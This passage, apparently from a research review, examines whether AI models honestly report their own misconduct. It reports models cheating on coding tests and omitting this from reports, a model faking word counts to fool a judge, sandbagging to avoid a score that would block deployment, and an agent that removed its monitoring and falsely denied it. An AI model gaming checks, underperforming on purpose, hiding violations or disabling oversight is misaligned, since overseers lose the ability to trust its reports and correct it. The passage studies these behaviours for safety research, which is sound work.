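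Concealment also lowers the AUROC. Suppose a model's reports have an AUROC of 0.95 when it hides nothing. If it then describes 40% of its violations with the same confidence as its honest work, the AUROC falls to 0.77. If it gives those violations higher confidence than any of its honest work, the AUROC falls to 0.57. An overseer who reviewed the outputs with the lowest reported confidence would then miss the violations the model chose to hide.

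Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, found a large gap between recognising and reporting. They gave seven models small coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. A model could therefore pass every test only by breaking a rule.

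Two Claude models never cheated, and reported the contradictory test in 238 of 240 attempts. The other five models cheated in 467 attempts. Two model judges agreed that the models recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of those attempts, but explained it clearly in the final report in only 30%. Kimi K3 explained it in 70 of 83 cases and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none of 120. In many reports, the models truthfully stated that all tests passed but didn't explain how they got them to pass.

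This analysis was exploratory, and nobody asked the models directly whether they had broken a rule, so most of the failures were omissions. The conflicting instructions also had a large effect. When Ozer and Nti added instructions telling the models that the specification took priority and to report any conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further attempts.

Training can make models more forthcoming. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep its reward for the answer and earn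 another by reporting the cheating in its confession.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the second reward, because a model that cheated on a test can show exactly how, and a judge can check that more easily than it could find the cheating alone. In one experiment, the model learned to fool a weak judge by writing false word counts after its sentences. The same judge graded the confessions, yet by the end of training the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

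Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it didn't confess to depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half of the cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

With an improved version of the training, Barak and colleagues later found that the model was more likely to admit that bad behavior had made it fail an objective. But results got worse on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying to avoid a score that would have prevented its deployment. They also warn that a model may confess honestly when asked the questions people thought of, but not when asked others.

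Other evidence suggests that honesty training can generalize beyond its examples. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), training models to admit factual mistakes also made them more likely to reveal hidden objectives. But the incentive to conceal them was weak because it came from an instruction in the prompt, not from a goal the model had acquired in training.

A confession also isn't proof of misconduct. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) found that confession rates varied greatly with the wording of the question, and a control model with no implanted quirk made a specific, false confession. Using self-reports as a penalty can also create false alarms. *HACKTRACE* (2026) penalised a self-reported cheating score during training on code. Late in training, that score had risen to 0.37 for honest solutions, compared with 0.01 for a detector trained on behavior.

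False denials have also happened outside experiments. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that removed a monitoring system while migrating a program and then falsely told the user that it hadn't. OpenAI had no "satisfying explanation" for the behavior, so the incident doesn't establish that the agent meant to deceive. An overseer who relied on the agent's answer would have believed the monitoring was still in place, but checking the program would have shown that it was gone.
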